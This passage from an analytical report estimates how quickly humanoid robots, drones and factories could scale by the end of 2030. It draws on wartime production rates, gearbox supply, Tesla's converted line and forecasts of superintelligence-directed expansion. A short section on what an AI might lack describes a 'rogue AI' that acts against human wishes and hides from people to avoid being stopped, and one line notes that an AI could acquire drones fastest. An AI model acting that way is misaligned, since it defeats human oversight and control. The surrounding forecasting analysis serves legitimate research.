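The annual multiplier of 1.32 for drones is far below the tenfold growth in a year that Ukrainian officials reported. It is close to the growth in world output of all kinds of drones, so that row probably mixes attack drones with commercial and hobby models.

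The three methods agree when the historical product was already growing about as fast as humanoids are. That was true of American tanks, so all three give 16 to 18 million. American fighter output had been growing only 1.25-fold a year. Its annual multiplier slightly more than doubled, but its doubling time fell from 37 months to 8. If the doubling time for humanoids fell in the same proportion, from nine months to two, factories would be making about 70 billion a year by the end of 2030, or more than eight per person.

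Scaling the doubling time would be right if a shock sped up every step of production by the same proportion, as it might if everyone worked longer hours. But fighter production grew slowly before the war mostly because there were few orders. Orders removed that obstacle, which humanoid makers face less because their sales are already multiplying. The method can't be used for rubber and shells, because an industry that isn't growing has no doubling time to shorten. It also isn't always the most optimistic method. The robotic arm industry is growing so slowly that scaling its doubling time by the fighter case would raise its multiplier only to 1.5, compared with 2.4 from scaling the multiplier and 2.8 from copying it.

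The argument for copying the multiplier is that once demand is unlimited, growth depends on how long it takes to build factories and machine tools, however fast the industry grew before. The American lead times support this. But the method gives an implausible result when applied to Soviet tanks. If humanoid output just kept doubling every nine months, it would reach 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030. Copying the Soviet multiplier gives less than half that, which implies that unlimited demand would reduce output. The German invasion makes the Soviet growth rate a poor guide to a peaceful expansion.

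Scaling the multiplier avoids both of these absurd results, which is a fair practical reason to use it. But nobody has explained why the ratio should carry over from one product to another. The method assumes that an industry growing 2.5-fold a year can accelerate as much as one growing 1.25-fold. The faster-growing industry probably can't, because its managers are already rushing to hire people and equip plants.

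A forecast of 10 to 30 million humanoids requires output to grow 50- to 150-fold in three years. American military aircraft output grew more slowly even in its best three years, increasing 22-fold by number (1939 to 1942) and 31-fold by weight (1940 to 1943). Only heavy bombers matched the top of the range, growing 155-fold between 1940 and 1943, and they started from 61 aircraft. If humanoid output grew by the same multiples as American fighters and tanks, it would reach 4.4 to 18 million a year, which seems a more defensible range for a well-run human effort, as long as the parts are available.

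### How much of the forecast is trend

The wartime evidence contributes less to the estimate of 10 to 30 million humanoids a year than the assumed growth without a shock does. The wartime factors of 1.4 and 2.2 a year compound to 2.7 and 10.6 over three years. Assuming that humanoid production would have kept doubling every nine months without any shock contributes a factor of 16. The table shows how the result changes with that assumption, again starting from 200,000 a year.

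| Doubling time before the shock | Output at the end of 2030 without a shock | Multiplier scaled by 1.4 | Multiplier scaled by 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.0 million | 2.6 million | 10 million |
| 12 months | 1.6 million | 4.4 million | 17 million |
| 9 months | 3.2 million | 8.8 million | 34 million |
| 6 months | 12.8 million | 35 million | 136 million |

Market forecasts suggest slower growth than a nine-month doubling time. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments to rise from about 60,000 in 2026 to half a million by 2030, a doubling time of about 16 months. Bank of America expects them to rise from 90,000 to 1.2 million, a doubling time of about 13 months. Both forecasts are presumably for a market without a sudden leap in what robots can do. Analysts' recent forecasts for humanoids have been too low, as Morgan Stanley's revision shows. But using a doubling time of 16 months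 instead of 9 changes the forecast by more than a factor of three, nearly as much as the difference between the Soviet tank and American fighter ratios.

All these figures are annual rates at the end of 2030. Only about half that many robots would be built during 2030, because output would still be climbing steeply.

### Factories

Applying a growth rate from the first day of the shock also ignores the time it takes to build new plants. Denain and Rivière estimate that a Chinese company with unlimited money could build a robot factory in 6 to 9 months, though 10 to 12 months is usual. They estimate that most Western countries need more than two years. Converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. They expect robot makers to spend much of 2028 adding capacity, which leaves about two years of full-speed growth.

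Correcting for this lowers the forecast. If output follows the nine-month trend through 2028 and then grows at the accelerated rates for two years, it reaches 6 to 15 million robots a year instead of 9 to 34 million. If output stays flat in 2028, it reaches only 2.5 to 6 million.

Factory space does not look like a serious obstacle. Agility Robotics has a 70,000-square-foot plant in Oregon, where it aims to build 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume it will build 60 percent of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot of a car factory. At that rate, building 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build those plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. By comparison, American aircraft companies and their suppliers employed almost 2.1 million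 people in 1943.

But the density figure depends on a company's target. The plant has been making 150 to 500 robots a year, so the assumed output is at least 12 times its actual output. A lack of orders may explain much of the difference. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Agility expected to ship only "hundreds" of robots in 2025 from a factory that could supposedly build more than 10,000. The similarity to car plants makes the assumption plausible, but the Mesquite shell factory is a reason not to treat planned capacity as output.

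### Gearboxes and other parts

The harder problem is getting enough parts, above all *reducers*, the precision gears between a robot's motors and its joints. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. In the design that Denain and Rivière use for their estimates, six are planetary gearboxes, which suit joints that carry a lot of weight, such as the thighs. The world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes a year. The table shows how many humanoids the current supply of each part would allow, and how much that supply would have to grow to support 10 million humanoids a year. It assumes that robot makers could take the entire world supply, although in practice they couldn't.

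| Part | Humanoids a year from present world supply | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary gearboxes | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Cycloidal gearboxes | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Strain wave gears | 1 million | 10-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| High-resolution encoders (position sensors) | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3-fold |
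| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2-fold |

Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are so plentiful that even a hundredfold increase in robot production would not exhaust the supply. Public data on some of the scarcer parts are poor, so their true limits may be higher than the table shows.

Makers of reducers already plan to expand. Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. With a shock, they consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million. Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips because they require accuracy to within micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers, often located in the same industrial districts as their customers, are also investing heavily and accepting low profits.

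This estimate is only a partly independent check on the wartime rates, because it assumes that output of reducers, the scarcest part, could grow 10- to 30-fold in three years. That is an annual multiplier of 2.2 to 3.1, about as fast as American fighter makers expanded during the war. The estimate still improves on the simpler forecast because it identifies the industry that would have to expand that fast.

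Hands could make the shortage worse. The current version of Tesla's Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators (motorized joints) in each hand. If most makers copied it, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers, and the 5 to 15 million robots would shrink to 5 million at most. Many of the smaller reducers for fingers would also have to come from new production lines. But much warehouse and light factory work doesn't require humanlike hands, and better software has let robots with simple grippers do surprisingly precise work.

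Taking both factories and parts into account, Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is "clearly achievable". They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively, and think more than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably robots with simpler hands. The top of the "clearly achievable" range is slightly below the 3.2 million that the nine-month trend would give without a shock. The range may be cautious, but it is more likely that the trend would have slowed anyway as makers ran short of gears.

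Parts limit the output of other robots differently. For four-legged robots, scaling the multiplier gives 15 to 60 million a year, but the analysis of factories and parts supports a central estimate of 8 to 15 million. Drones depend less on special factories and precision gears, so makers could raise output sooner. Denain and Rivière think 100 to 200 million drones a year is achievable by the end of 2030, and 300 to 500 million is ambitious but physically plausible. An AI could therefore acquire drones considerably faster than robots with legs or hands.

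### Tesla's converted car line

Tesla is now trying to convert a car plant to make humanoid robots. It stopped building its Model S and Model X cars at Fremont, California, in early May 2026 (Lambert 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). Workers cleared the old line in 46 days (Teslarati, *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*), and on 21 October the company announced that it had begun making its Optimus robot there (ETV Bharat 2026, *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week*). The conversion took less than six months from the last car to the first production-quality robots, slightly less than the 6 to 10 months that Denain and Rivière estimated.

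A company can start a production line well before it can run it at full capacity. Lambert, relaying a report in The Information, writes that Tesla went from a few dozen robots a week in the spring to several hundred a week in August. Tesla uses most of them for testing and collecting data, and it does not plan to sell this version. The hands are fragile, and suppliers struggle to maintain quality as they make more parts. The company does not expect to deliver robots to other businesses until about the end of 2027.

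Converting the building did not give Tesla a supply of parts. In an earnings call excerpted by AllMind, Elon Musk said that a new electric car could use existing suppliers for its wheels, mirrors and glass, but that "with Optimus, there is no supply chain." *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that the robot has about 10,000 parts and that Musk expects the weakest supplier to determine output. American shell production has the same problem, even though a shell has far fewer parts.

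Tesla managers reportedly want to make more than 1,000 robots a week by the end of 2026, and Musk is aiming for 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. That would be a 20-fold rise in a year, whereas the fastest case in Denain and Rivière's table grew 4.65-fold. It would also mean a million robots a year from Tesla alone, five times the world total in their scenario. Tesla's record is a reason not to rely on this target. The company had planned to build 5,000 robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, and Musk now warns that output will rise slowly at first.

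### A billion robots a year

Some writers expect far more than 10 or 30 million robots. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, bases his estimate on the weight of cars. The world builds about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms, which would be enough for 1.7 billion robots of 80 kilograms. Todd assumes that half of this capacity could be switched to robots, which gives about 840 million a year, and he rounds this to a billion. He thinks car makers might reach that rate in under five years, since in the Second World War they switched to aircraft and tanks "in a matter of years".

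An estimate based on floor space is about a tenth of Todd's. If a humanoid needs about as much factory floor as a car, as Denain and Rivière's figures suggest, converting every car plant in the world would yield only about 80 million robots a year. Tesla's plans are closer to Todd's ratio, because it has sized its Fremont line for a million robots a year in space that used to build two low-volume cars. Nobody has yet run a humanoid factory at close to either density, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

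Comparing robots and cars by weight also ignores how much work goes into each kilogram. Readers pointed out in the discussion *Once robots can do physical jobs* that a humanoid has many more joints and motors than a car, and that its parts need more machining. They also expected shortages of rare-earth metals, and Todd mentioned a suggestion that batteries for a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's present lithium output. He accepted that robots might need twice as much processing as cars, but replied that he meant his estimate to be right only to the nearest factor of ten. A reader of Todd's original post objected that the factory is rarely the bottleneck, because large car plants depend on networks of specialised suppliers. This reader thought building the equivalent for robots would take 20 years.

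The objection about suppliers seems the most serious. A billion humanoids a year would require about 2,000 times today's supply of planetary gearboxes. To reach that in five years, gearbox makers would have to multiply their output by 4.6 every year, roughly the rate at which the United States built its synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. The wartime precedent for converting car factories is also weaker than it looks, because American car companies made much of their contribution to aircraft production in new plants. Todd notes that if robot makers couldn't use car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year.

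Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes forecasts about AI, also arrived at a figure of one billion, but by different reasoning. Commenting on Todd's post, he imagined a repeat of the Second World War mobilization in which people believed humanoid robots were the key to victory. From a quick look at the data, he thought combat aircraft production had grown about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. He concluded that humanoid output might grow tenfold a year "for a couple years", and suggested it could rise from 10,000 a year to a billion in five years. He called these "wild guesses". Both he and Todd gave separate, faster estimates for an expansion directed by superintelligent AI.

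Todd replied that tenfold growth for five years "sounds like a lot" and that the wartime economy "didn't quite achieve that", which understates the gap. Five years of tenfold growth multiply output by 100,000, whereas American aircraft output grew only 64-fold, even by weight, in the five years to 1944. Kokotajlo's figure of a billion robots also doesn't follow from his description of the war. Two years of tenfold growth followed by three years of doubling would take output from 10,000 robots a year to 8 million.

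## How much time AI direction could save

The robot forecasts above assume that people run the expansion. Most writers who expect superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, think it would run the expansion faster. Their estimates of how much faster are judgements, because nobody has seen an AI direct an industrial build-up, but some of their reasons can be tested against the wartime record.

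### What writers on AI expect

Todd guesses that a scale-up assisted by superintelligence could go 2 to 10 times faster than any in history. He expects advanced AI to help manage factory construction and the first robots to work on building sites day and night, but he doesn't use either expectation to calculate the range.

Kokotajlo went further in his comment on Todd's post, guessing that the world would be building a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. He imagined an AI that studies two decades of data from car and robot companies and needs only a week to plan how to refit existing factories. People would carry out the plan in six months, and the factories would then make about a million robots a year. He also thinks that Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX moves about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, and that a superintelligence should outdo Musk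 by at least as much as Musk outdoes his competitors. He therefore treats about five times wartime speed as a lower bound, provided that superintelligence takes part at every level. Rodriguez summarizes Kokotajlo's view as a robot economy "in months" when introducing a podcast interview with him.

Kokotajlo is also a co-author of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario published that April. In one of its two endings, AI becomes superintelligent at the end of 2027. The United States and China then set up special economic zones where AI acts as central planner and governments waive regulations. Through phones and augmented-reality glasses, the AI tells human workers how to build factories in every detail. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and his co-authors model this on the conversion of car factories in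 the Second World War, but expect it to go faster because superintelligences manage the whole process.

How impressive a million robots a month would be depends on the type of robot. The world already made about 2.75 million wheeled robots a month in 2025. A million humanoids a month would be 12 million a year, more than the 5 to 10 million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible after three years under human direction. With present designs, making that many would require 24 times the world's current supply of planetary gearboxes. In the scenario, the AI designs robots that are easier to make, which avoids some of this problem.

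Others expect a much slower expansion. A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion robots. The contributor points to driverless taxis, which already work but will take years to spread because companies need factories and regulatory approval. However, ordinary businesses are rolling out those taxis without the urgency of a national effort or the direction of a superintelligence.

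### The bomber plant behind the one-year estimate

Scott Alexander, another co-author of the scenario, explained the figure of a million robots a month in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The fastest conversion he and his colleagues could find was the American car industry's switch to bombers, which he said took about three years from the decision until the factories were making a bomber an hour. He called the process "kind of a comedy of errors" and estimated that a superintelligence could do it three times faster, in about a year, if everything went right.

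The figure of one bomber an hour matches Ford's Willow Run plant, which was newly built rather than converted. Correcting this doesn't change the precedent's timeline much, since converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines took about as long as building a new engine plant. How much of the three years was due to Ford's mistakes matters more. Ford had to redraw the whole bomber from incomplete drawings, which an AI could presumably have done in days. But new American aircraft assembly plants took 31 months on average from the start of construction to full operation, so Ford's particular mistakes can't account for most of the time. To finish in a year, an AI would also have to shorten the construction, tooling and training that were also slow at other companies.

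The scenario also needs many factories at once. Twelve million robots of 80 kilograms each would weigh almost twice as much as all the aircraft the United States built in 1944, but less than 1 percent as much as the cars the world builds in a year. Raw industrial capacity therefore looks sufficient, but getting suitable tools and parts to every converted plant in the same year would be much harder.

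Patel objected that bombers were much simpler than humanoid robots. Alexander replied that wartime bomber factories were also much simpler than modern car factories. Both points are fair, so the effect on conversion time is unclear.

In the same interview, Kokotajlo gave three reasons for thinking a year could be enough. There would be about a million AIs, they would think 50 to 100 times as fast as people, and they would learn more from each experiment than the best human could. The first two would mainly speed up planning and analysis. The third matters more directly for factories, because a manager who learns more from each trial needs fewer trials. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the expansion might take several years.

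Alexander also argued that Musk's companies are limited by how much time he has. A rocket's supply chain has perhaps 10,000 parts, and Musk can press people to speed up only a few of them, whereas an AI could assign a copy of itself to each. This is a good argument where managers' attention is scarce. But AI copies would have helped less in 1942, because the War Production Board lacked authority more than it lacked analysis. Patel answered that SpaceX still needed two decades of experiments, many of which failed in ways nobody expected. He guessed that robots and factories could carry on without people around 2040, though he said he would need to think through the numbers.

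### Faster at what?

"Five times faster" can mean that the first output arrives in a fifth of the time or that output then doubles in a fifth of the time, and the two have very different consequences. The table applies several speed-ups to the 31-month average for a new American aircraft plant and to the ten-month doubling time of American aircraft output by weight.

| Speed-up | Lead time | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
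|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 months | 10 months | 2.3-fold |
| 2 times | 15.5 months | 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| 3 times | 10.3 months | 3.3 months | 12-fold |
| 5 times | 6.2 months | 2 months | 64-fold |
| 10 times | 3.1 months | 1 month | 4,096-fold |

The top of Todd's range is much easier to believe for building a single factory than for growing an industry. Building one plant in three months would be remarkable, but multiplying an industry's output 4,096-fold in a year would also require every supplier to keep up.

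The table also shows that a fivefold speed-up of wartime growth would fall far short of Kokotajlo's billion robots. If humanoid output starts at 50,000 a year and grows five times as fast as wartime aircraft output did, it reaches 3.2 million a year after twelve months. To reach a billion in that time, it would have to double about every 26 days, roughly 12 times as fast as aircraft output did. Kokotajlo's figure is so much higher because he assumed that people alone could raise output from 10,000 to a billion in five years, far faster than American industry grew during the war. His fivefold speed-up may still be right.

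Calling fivefold a lower bound is also too confident. A lower bound has to hold even if the AI meets ordinary obstacles, such as a machine-tool maker already working at full capacity. The gap between SpaceX and Blue Origin shows that two companies in one industry can differ greatly in speed, but it compares an exceptional company with a slow one, so it doesn't show how much faster the exceptional company could go.

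### AI-directed human labour

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought estimate what AI could gain by directing human workers before robots replace them. Workers would carry phones or wear sensors, so that an AI could watch the work and advise each of them as they went along. It would also use the data to improve the methods of whole factories and to coordinate people on complicated projects. The estimate is that physical output could rise about tenfold, from three factors:

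2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

The factor for *more productive workers* comes from differences between people in the same firm. In one study of mostly manual jobs, workers one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times as much as the average. If output follows a bell curve, workers three standard deviations above the mean, about one in 740, produce 1.6 times the average. A similar study implies 1.9 times. Davidson and Hadshar assume AI advice could bring almost everyone up to the level of these top workers, and allow that it could raise them further.

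Advice can teach workers better technique but can't give them strength or stamina. On an assembly line that moves at a fixed speed, a faster worker waits for the next unit unless someone speeds up the line. Boeing's Seattle plant reached its highest efficiency with mostly inexperienced workers, so good organisation can make up for a lack of individual skill. But the estimate treats organisation and individual skill as separate factors and multiplies them, which counts some of the gain twice if a well-run factory already gets good work from average people.

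The factor for *better-run organisations* is the largest and probably the least certain. According to the studies that Davidson and Hadshar use, raising a firm's productivity by two standard deviations would multiply it by 1.7 to 3.7. They chose two standard deviations instead of three because AI without advanced robots could not quickly improve a firm's equipment. That may not fully account for differences in equipment, and it doesn't account for differences in markets and products at all. A firm with a popular brand can charge more for the same work, which looks like higher productivity if researchers measure output in money. A factory with large, steady orders for one product also stops less often to change tools than one with many small orders.

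Suppose a firm produces three times as much value per worker as the average firm, has three times as much capital per worker, and charges 20 percent more. Field gives capital a weight of 0.3, so the extra capital accounts for a factor of 3^0.3, or 1.39, and the higher price accounts for a factor of 1.2. That leaves a factor of 3 / (1.39 × 1.2), or 1.8, for management and everything else. An AI that copied only the firm's management would get at most 1.8 times as much output from an average firm.

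Comparing factories that make the same product removes part of this problem. Three Soviet factories took an average of 1,700 hours to make a V-2 tank engine, and the best took 600. If they had all matched the best, the same workers could have made about 2.8 times as many engines, which is close to the estimate's factor of 3. But this figure comes from only three factories, which may have had different tools. Making the extra engines would also have required enough metal and machine time.

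The third factor, *more manual workers*, assumes that people move to physical jobs once AI does their desk work. Doubling the workforce doubles output only if the new workers have machines to use. If factories and equipment stay the same and labour has a weight of 0.7, output rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.6. A single favoured industry can grow far more. American aircraft makers and their subcontractors, for example, increased employment about 20-fold. But such an industry takes most of its new workers from other industries, which the whole economy can't do.

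More cautious assumptions give a gain of about fourfold instead of tenfold. Suppose each worker becomes 1.6 times as productive and the number of workers doubles, so effective labour is 3.2 times as large. With the same plant, output is multiplied by 3.2^0.7, or about 2.3. If better management adds a factor of 1.8, the total is about 4. These inputs are no more certain than Forethought's, but comparing the two estimates shows how much of the tenfold gain depends on assuming that management explains the whole productivity gap between firms and that there are enough machines for every worker. The lower estimate could still be too low for countries where firms are badly run, and too high for steel mills and chemical plants that already run day and night.

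In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, is more cautious about how soon the whole economy would grow. He uses US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other, and assumes AI that can do the work humans do but is not superintelligent. He finds that even with massive investment, overall production would take several years to double, because the machine tools needed to build robots and automated factories are scarce. He estimates that electricity generation alone would take about four years to double. His main analysis keeps production methods as they were in 2017, so it leaves out most of the improvements that Forethought expects. Those improvements would have to be very large to turn several years per doubling into a quick tenfold rise.

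If AI direction raised output tenfold over three years, it would multiply output by only about 2.15 a year. The gains would then stop, because people can work only so efficiently. Multiplying this factor by the wartime aircraft rate of 2.3, for nearly fivefold growth a year, would count many of the same improvements twice, because rising output per worker already supplied between a third and just under half of the wartime growth in airframes.

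### Speeding up the critical path

Instead of guessing one speed-up for a whole project, a forecaster can list the steps on its critical path and divide each by its own speed-up. If step i takes tᵢ months under human direction and AI makes it sᵢ times faster, then:

new duration = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ

overall speed-up = old duration / new duration

Computer engineers use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster processor speeds up a program that also has to wait for other things. The overall speed-up depends mostly on the steps that improve least.

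A hypothetical factory needs 8 months for design and approvals, 10 for construction, and 6 for tool delivery and testing. Suppose AI makes design and approvals 10 times faster and construction twice as fast, but can't speed up tool delivery or testing.

| Step | Human direction | Speed-up | AI direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and approvals | 8 months | 10 | 0.8 months |
| Construction | 10 months | 2 | 5 months |
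| Tool delivery and testing | 6 months | 1 | 6 months |
| Total | 24 months | 2.0 | 11.8 months |

Although the AI does the intellectual work ten times faster, the project goes only about twice as fast, which is the bottom of Todd's range. Making that work instantaneous would save only about 24 more days. The tenfold speed-up for the first step is generous, because officials have to grant approvals, and an AI can speed up the preparation of an application much more than the officials' review of it.

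An AI could save more by changing the order of the steps. Suppose making the tools takes 4 of the last 6 months, and installing and testing them takes 2. If the company orders the tools when construction starts, they arrive before the building is ready. The AI-directed project then takes 0.8 + 5 + 2, or 7.8 months, about three times as fast as the original 24. Human managers can also order early, as the War Department allowed in 1940. The human project would then take 8 + 10 + 2, or 20 months, so the AI-directed project would be about 2.6 times as fast.

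Using an existing building has a similar effect. Without the construction step, the AI in the first example would finish in 6.8 months and people in 14, so the AI would still be about twice as fast. Comparing an AI that converts factories with people who build new ones overstates the time AI saves, because some of the saving comes from already having the buildings.

The estimated savings also depend on which human project is used for comparison. An AI that doubled the speed of a typical two-year Western project would still be slower than the people who got Tesla's Shanghai plant into trial production in 8 months. Better direction could probably save more time on slow projects, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the same speedup to slow and fast projects.

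Better direction could also prevent failures, which an estimate based on a list of steps doesn't count. The shell plant at Mesquite, for example, failed because its contractor chose an unproven process. If a quarter of 24-month projects fail and have to start again from nothing, each success takes 24 / 0.75, or 32 months on average. If AI direction cuts the duration to 11.8 months and the failure rate to 5 percent, the average falls to 12.4 months. That is a speed-up of 2.6, compared with 2 from the shorter duration alone. How many failures an AI could prevent is unknown, but avoiding a bad choice of machinery may save more time than planning quickly.

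### What a fivefold speed-up would require

A fivefold speed-up would cut the 24-month project to 4.8 months. Design and approvals would still take 0.8 months, which leaves 4 months for everything else. The AI could meet that schedule if construction took 2 months, five times faster than under human direction, and tool delivery and testing took another 2, three times faster.

A few projects did shorten physical steps this much, such as the two-week installation of a press in Chelyabinsk and xAI's data centre in Memphis. But the press already had its foundations, and xAI had an empty factory and could buy finished equipment. To match these projects regularly, an AI would need enough workers for every shift and tools that were already in stock or it could take from another user.

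The AI could also redesign the product so that making it required fewer special tools. Binder argues that robots don't have to resemble people, and that a robotic arm could have tools attached directly instead of a hand to grip them. Such a robot would not need the small, precise gears that go into fingers. *AI 2027* relies on similar gains when it assumes designs generations ahead of today's. But a redesign only helps if suppliers can already make the parts it uses, because otherwise the AI would have to wait for those parts instead of the gears.

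It is harder to judge how much time AI could save on testing. Alexander told Patel that a superintelligence would probably have much better simulations than engineers have now, and so could replace many physical trials. That seems plausible for the layout of a factory or the movement of a robot arm, which engineers already simulate. It is less clear for wear, faulty materials and other problems that may appear only after a machine has run for months. A manufacturer could start shipping robots before knowing how long they would last. That might be sensible in an emergency, but the manufacturer would have to repair or scrap some of them later.

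A tenfold speed-up would require finishing the whole project in 2.4 months. Design and approvals would take 0.8 months, leaving about seven weeks to put up the building, obtain the tools, and test them. An AI might meet that schedule by assembling simple robots from plentiful parts in an existing building, as Ukrainian workshops do with drones. To build a new precision-gear plant that quickly, it would probably need a much faster way to make machine tools.

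### AI as a planner and manager today

Current AI systems provide little direct evidence that AI could greatly speed up factories. Binder, who expects AI to transform production, describes watching Anthropic's AI system Claude run a small store as "a bit like watching a child running a lemonade stand". He also failed to automate his own job. A small store is much simpler than a factory, which needs suppliers, permits and construction crews. Binder mainly argues, reasonably, that AI has improved very quickly and that its present awkwardness is a poor guide to its future abilities. But anyone who forecasts a fivefold speed-up is then relying on abilities that AI has yet to demonstrate.

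AI has gone further in software. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But software releases don't speed up as much as coding does if people still have to decide what to build, then review and test the code.

In a hypothetical release, coding takes 40 percent of the time. If AI makes only the coding four times faster, the critical-path formula gives an overall speed-up of 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/4), or about 1.4.

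A superintelligence could also take over most of the other tasks, which might speed up software development far more. In a factory, it could take over design, scheduling and purchasing, but construction and tool delivery would take less time only if it also found faster ways to do the physical work.

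## Wartime conditions an AI might lack

Even a perfect manager can't build a factory without land, workers, materials and permission. Wartime governments got these by giving orders or by spending almost without limit. Whether an AI could do the same depends on its position:

- A *government adviser* plans the expansion for officials who can turn its plans into orders. It may inherit the state's powers, but only while officials follow its advice.
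- A *company manager* runs a private business. It has to buy what it needs and obey the same laws as its competitors.
- A *rogue AI* acts against human wishes. It needs everything a company manager needs, and it also has to keep people from noticing and stopping it.

The wartime growth rates come from expansions that governments ran, so they apply best to an AI that advises a government. Estimates for an AI that manages a company, or for a rogue AI, need larger corrections.

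### Legal authority

An American president has less power over industry today than Roosevelt had in 1942. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally covered requisitioning, wages and prices, labour disputes and credit, but Congress let those parts expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Cancian and colleagues recount that the Supreme Court also ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize steel mills to keep them running during a strike.

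The president can still put government orders ahead of others and help pay for new capacity. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president can impose such priorities only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs any other way would cause real hardship in the civilian market.

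A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would allow priority orders only in a declared emergency or disaster. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), it would also limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. That total of about 18 months is shorter than the 31 months the average wartime aircraft plant took to reach full operation. The Defense Production Act is also temporary. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported that it was due to expire in December 2026, and it had already lapsed for several weeks in late 2025.

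A real emergency might remove these limits. Congress gave Roosevelt broad new powers within two weeks of Pearl Harbor. A government adviser would probably have enough authority if leaders thought the expansion was necessary for survival, but much less if they saw it as ordinary economic policy.

A company manager can't order another firm to give up its gearboxes, so it has to outbid the other buyers. Suppose they cut their purchases by e percent for every 1 percent rise in price. To free half the supply, the price has to rise by a factor of:

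2^(1/e)

If e is 1, the price doubles. If e is 0.25, perhaps because the part is essential and makes up little of a machine's cost, the price rises 16-fold. Unlike requisition, high prices give suppliers a reason to expand, but few companies could pay them across a whole economy. American government purchases rose from 9 to 44 percent of GDP during the war. The same shift today would cost more than $10 trillion a year, roughly 15 times what the four largest data-centre builders planned to invest in 2026.

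A company also has to wait for permits. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes a bipartisan proposal that would limit full federal environmental reviews to two years and shorter ones to one year, and would give opponents 150 days to sue. Many factories on private land need no federal review, but the mines and power lines that supply them often do. Even under the proposed limits, a company could lose most of the time it saved on design and construction.

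### Public consent and willing workers

Public opinion delayed American rearmament for years. Congress passed neutrality laws in the 1930s, and in 1939 Roosevelt asked only for particular measures because the country might not have supported a large programme. Cancian and colleagues note that the Navy could expand first because isolationists found warships acceptable. The growth rates from 1940 onward therefore come from a period when the public had largely accepted rearmament. A forecast that starts on the day AI becomes capable should add the time needed to gain similar public acceptance, which could take weeks if there is an attack and years if there is not.

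Workers' cooperation matters because Forethought expects people to do the physical work under AI direction before robots replace them. Wartime workers were helping to defeat an enemy, while people who build capable robots may be building their own replacements. In *AI 2027*, investors put trillions of dollars into the special economic zones, and very high salaries and company shares attract people who have lost their jobs to AI. That seems like a plausible way to recruit workers, but voters might still not allow the zones. In the scenario, most Americans want talks with China about a pause, but the government carries on.

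Pay also shows what work people are willing to do. A reader of Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?* argued that an AI could probably do the calculations that markets do, but would find it harder to learn people's preferences, such as the wage at which someone would agree to dig trenches. An AI planner that replaced wages with orders would lose that information and might get reluctant, careless work.

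Authoritarian governments could start a rapid industrial expansion sooner because they need less public agreement, but the wartime record gives little reason to expect them to grow faster after that. Harrison found no sign that the Soviet command system raised arms output faster than American contracts did. But both populations were fighting a country that had attacked them, so his comparison can't show what a command system achieves when people don't support the goal.

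### Idle workers and plant

The United States began its wartime expansion with 10.9 percent of its workers unemployed. In 2025 the rate was a little over 4 percent. Reducing it to the wartime low of 1.5 percent would raise employment by about 3 percent, compared with 10 percent from the wartime drop. With fewer unemployed workers to hire, a new expansion would have to take workers from other jobs sooner, which lowers the estimate for the whole economy more than for one favoured product.

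The office workers AI replaces could form a larger labor reserve than the unemployed of 1940, but only after companies have widely adopted AI. Factories would also have to train them, and many would quit, as factory workers did in 1942.

Spare industrial capacity is harder to create. In October 2026 the Trump administration used the Defense Production Act to put $150 million into raising petrol and diesel production. Tom Kloza, an adviser to Gulf Oil, told CBS News (*Trump to use the Defense Production Act*) that there was "no slack in U.S. refining", whatever politicians wanted. He thought the money might speed up some expansions or reopenings, but that these would take months. A government adviser would face the same problem in any industry already running at full capacity.

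### Convertible factories and local suppliers

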